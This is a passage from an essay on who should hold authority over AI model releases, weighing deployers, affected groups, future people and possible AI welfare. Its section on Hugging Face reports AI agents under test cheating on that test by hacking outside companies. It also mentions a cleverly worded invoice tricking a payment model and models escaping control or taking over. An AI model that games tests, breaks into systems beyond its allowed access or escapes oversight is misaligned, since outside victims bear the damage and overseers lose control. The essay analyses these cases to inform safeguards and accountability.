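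Suppose a bank uses a model to prepare payments. The provider may know that a cleverly worded invoice can trick the model, but only the bank knows whether it has approved the supplier, what the contract requires and who should sign. If the provider decided which payments went through, it would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence", because the bank would face the angry customers and the regulator. Wang also compares official guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and finds more support for sharing responsibility than for leaving final authority with providers. Even the EU, which puts strong duties on providers, requires deployers to monitor the system and keep logs.

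The division is sensible when an action's consequences fall mostly on the deployer, but less convincing when they fall on other people. If the bank's model sends a pensioner's savings to a thief, the bank bears part of the loss only because the law requires it to, and the pensioner had no say in either company's decision. Wang's principle that authority should go with consequences seems to give her a claim to some authority as well.

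Businesses that build on a model can reasonably ask for notice of changes, information about known faults and time to move to another model. Their investment does not entitle them to keep a dangerous model on the market. If it did, a developer could protect any model from recall by signing up enough business customers before anyone found the fault.

### People who do not exist yet

A release could affect people for centuries, but people who haven't been born yet can't vote, sue or write to a regulator. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that the all-affected principle can leave them out because nobody alive today can affect people who will live several generations from now.

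The best-known argument for a view of this kind comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A technology that changes where people work also changes whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have been born, so none of them can say that the release made them worse off.

If that settled the matter, a developer could ruin the twenty-third century without affecting anyone in it, a conclusion most people would reject. They can still agree with Tännsjö that future people have no claim to a vote. It matters how well people's lives go, whoever those people turn out to be, and this gives today's decision-makers a reason to consider the distant future, though it doesn't identify anyone whose permission they need. Children already alive differ because a release can clearly make a particular child worse off, and adults can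 speak for her.

The table applies two tests to the same release, the all-subjected principle and the size of each group's stake. Every group, except perhaps future people, counts under the all-affected principle.

| Group | Typical stake per person | Does the developer bind them? | Claim the stake supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Modest, mostly a gain | Yes, by contract | Notice, and compensation for a broken contract |
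| People exposed to misuse | A tiny chance of a serious loss | No | Power to stop the release, held by a public authority for them; compensation after harm |
| Defenders | Large, because their repairs protect others | Only as customers | Early notice and a voice |
| Workers | Sometimes very large | Only the developer's own staff | A voice, and help from public funds |
| Foreign nationals | Any of the above | Only as customers or staff | Notice and a voice through their governments; compensation after harm |
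| Businesses that build on the model | Sometimes their main product | Yes, by contract | Notice, and control over their own uses |
| Future people | Unknown | No | Consideration by others |

### The attack on Hugging Face

All these claims concern a release, but a model can do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes a swarm of agents that tried to cheat on a test by hacking various companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later cited the attack as one reason for his call to slow AI progress.

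OpenAI had decided to run a test and had made no release decision that Hugging Face could have contested. If the agents had attacked nobody, hardly anyone outside the company would have had a stake in the test. Anyone listing the affected parties beforehand would probably have left out Hugging Face, yet it became a victim. A list of everyone the test might possibly affect would have included every company whose computers the agents could reach.

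A rule that applies only to releases therefore starts too late for some of the people it should protect. Asking thousands of companies for permission before every test would be unworkable, and it would discourage developers from looking for dangerous behaviour before they sell a model. Outsiders could instead insist on general conditions for any test from which agents might escape, such as proof that the agents can't reach the internet, constant monitoring and immediate notice to anyone they attack. The developer should also pay for the damage, since the victims didn't agree to the test and couldn't have avoided it.

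OpenAI both provided the model and ran it, which affects the division of authority that Wang proposes. There was no separate deployer who could have refused permission for the agents' actions, so an outside check on tests like this would have to come from someone other than a deployer.

### Whether AI systems have interests that count

If some AI systems can feel pleasure or pain, a release might affect the model too. There is no conclusive evidence that any can, though some experts take the possibility seriously. In September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warned in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* that people at AI companies may give AI systems' interests far too much weight.

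Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of pleasure minus suffering across all beings that can feel, with no special priority for humans. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than people from the same resources, and developers could create them in enormous numbers, the theory would imply that these systems should get nearly all resources. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%.

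Hendrycks then applies the theory to release decisions. Suppose the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep humans in control. A utilitarian developer who thought this would deprive AI systems of a vast amount of happiness might still be tempted to release models able to take over. Hendrycks concludes that utilitarian influence at AI companies is an insider threat, and suggests that the US government might eventually block it.

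Hendrycks's evidence about what developers would do is weak. He lists personal and professional ties between senior staff at AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. But these ties don't show that someone would risk everybody's life for the movement's most extreme conclusion, and Hendrycks acknowledges that possibly none of the people he names endorse extinction. He also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate.

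A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, called Hendrycks's article well informed, but commenters disputed it. One said that people in the movement worry about human extinction almost obsessively. Another noted that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, for example because AI systems might be incapable of happiness or might suffer. They also objected that Hendrycks treats impartiality as mistaken because its conclusions are unwelcome, since slave owners would have found them unwelcome too.

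A developer who wants AI systems to be happy still has to solve the problem of control, because a model that escapes its developer's control will pursue whatever goals it has, which may not include anyone's happiness, human or artificial. Someone who gives AI welfare great weight and someone who gives it none could therefore both support delaying the release of a dangerous model.

Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. It fits how parents feel about their children but seems to give strangers too little weight. A commenter calculated from a table in the Eigenism paper that a family dog would count about 75% as much as all strangers from different cultures combined. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* asks whether you can matter 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. If these readings are fair,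 a developer that followed the theory would protect humans from replacement by AI but could ignore most of the people around the world whom its release put at risk.

Someone who accepts that AI systems might have interests still doesn't know how to weigh them. In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, the economics writer Noah Smith observes that nobody can directly compare one person's feelings with another's, and that he has never seen a credible estimate of how a pig's suffering compares with a human's. The comparison is even harder for an AI model, which has no brain like ours and has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings.

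Even a small probability could dominate the calculation. If a developer ran 100 million copies of a model and thought there was a 1% chance that each could feel as much as a person, they would count as a million people in an impartial sum, and twice as many copies would count as two million. Under the proportional rule, a developer could therefore gain influence over a decision by creating more beings with a stake in it, and it would also be the one claiming to know what they wanted.

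It is also unclear how a model's release would affect its interests. A release might mean more copies, more work, or more users who treat it badly. For now, the possibility that a model's welfare matters supports research and precautions that take little effort, but it gives no reason to let a developer cite that welfare against a delay that protects people.

### A right to be heard or a right to stop

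Many decisions affect people who have no right to make them. In Nozick's example, a woman is choosing whom to marry, and the suitors she rejects may be heartbroken but don't get a vote. ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review* gives a variation in which Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's proposal. The bet gives Sherlock a stake in her answer but no right to influence it. Similarly, betting on a developer's shares does not by itself give an investor a say over its releases.

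Valentini thinks the all-affected principle fails even if, as its defenders usually reply, it applies only within the limits of other people's rights. She separates who should make a decision from how they should make it, and argues that being affected matters mostly for how. When a university department appoints a lecturer, a small committee may decide on everyone's behalf as long as it considers the whole department's interests. The candidates are affected most, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. In her view, who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice and on which arrangement best serves that purpose in the circumstances.

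Saunders, who reformulated Mill's principle in terms of non-consensual harm, reaches a similar conclusion in *Defining the demos*. He argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have votes, and many beings with interests, such as infants, are not agents in the relevant sense. A group should be free to run its own affairs but not to injure outsiders, and democracy requires giving outsiders votes only when the injury can't be avoided. In the lake example, the towns wouldn't need to give the river villages votes on a plan that doesn't affect the river. If the fish put the villages at risk, the towns should change the plan, and outvoting the villages would not make the original plan acceptable.

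In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich more directly opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds, that broad participation takes a great deal of time and money, and that it is the wrong response to the injustices its supporters want to correct. He would rather improve existing democratic institutions.

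The case of the exposed patient supports him on participation, since she would gain little from a seat at the developer's meetings. But existing institutions answer to the voters of one country, and most of the people a model could harm may live in others. Better government in Washington would help them only if it also considered people who can't vote in the United States.

A right to be considered can give people almost no protection if the developer alone decides whether it has considered everyone. The developer could strengthen that right by publishing what it expects a release to do to each group, inviting objections and explaining in writing why it rejected them. Fung and Gray count a legal duty to review how a decision affects people as a form of influence, though a weaker one than a vote. An independent body would have to be able to reject a careless review, because otherwise the developer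 could repeat the same reassurances before every release.

The power to stop a release needs a further justification, such as a serious risk of harm to people who have not agreed to it. The translator and the patient are both affected, but only the patient faces an attack that violates her rights. Thousands of patients can't each hold a veto, so a public authority has to exercise the power for them, under the same conditions as any other override.

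The law would still have to set the level of danger at which regulators may block a model. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let them do so over a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Zeteo describes this as permission to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people at a time. That would be an unfair description of any threshold for a ban, because a company can still owe compensation for harm below it. But the complaint identifies a real gap, since a model likely to kill 40 people would seem to need stopping too. A threshold that also considered probability, as Feinberg's rules do, could cover both a likely accident that kills 40 and an unlikely one that kills thousands. Which models regulators could block would also depend on whether the count included people abroad.
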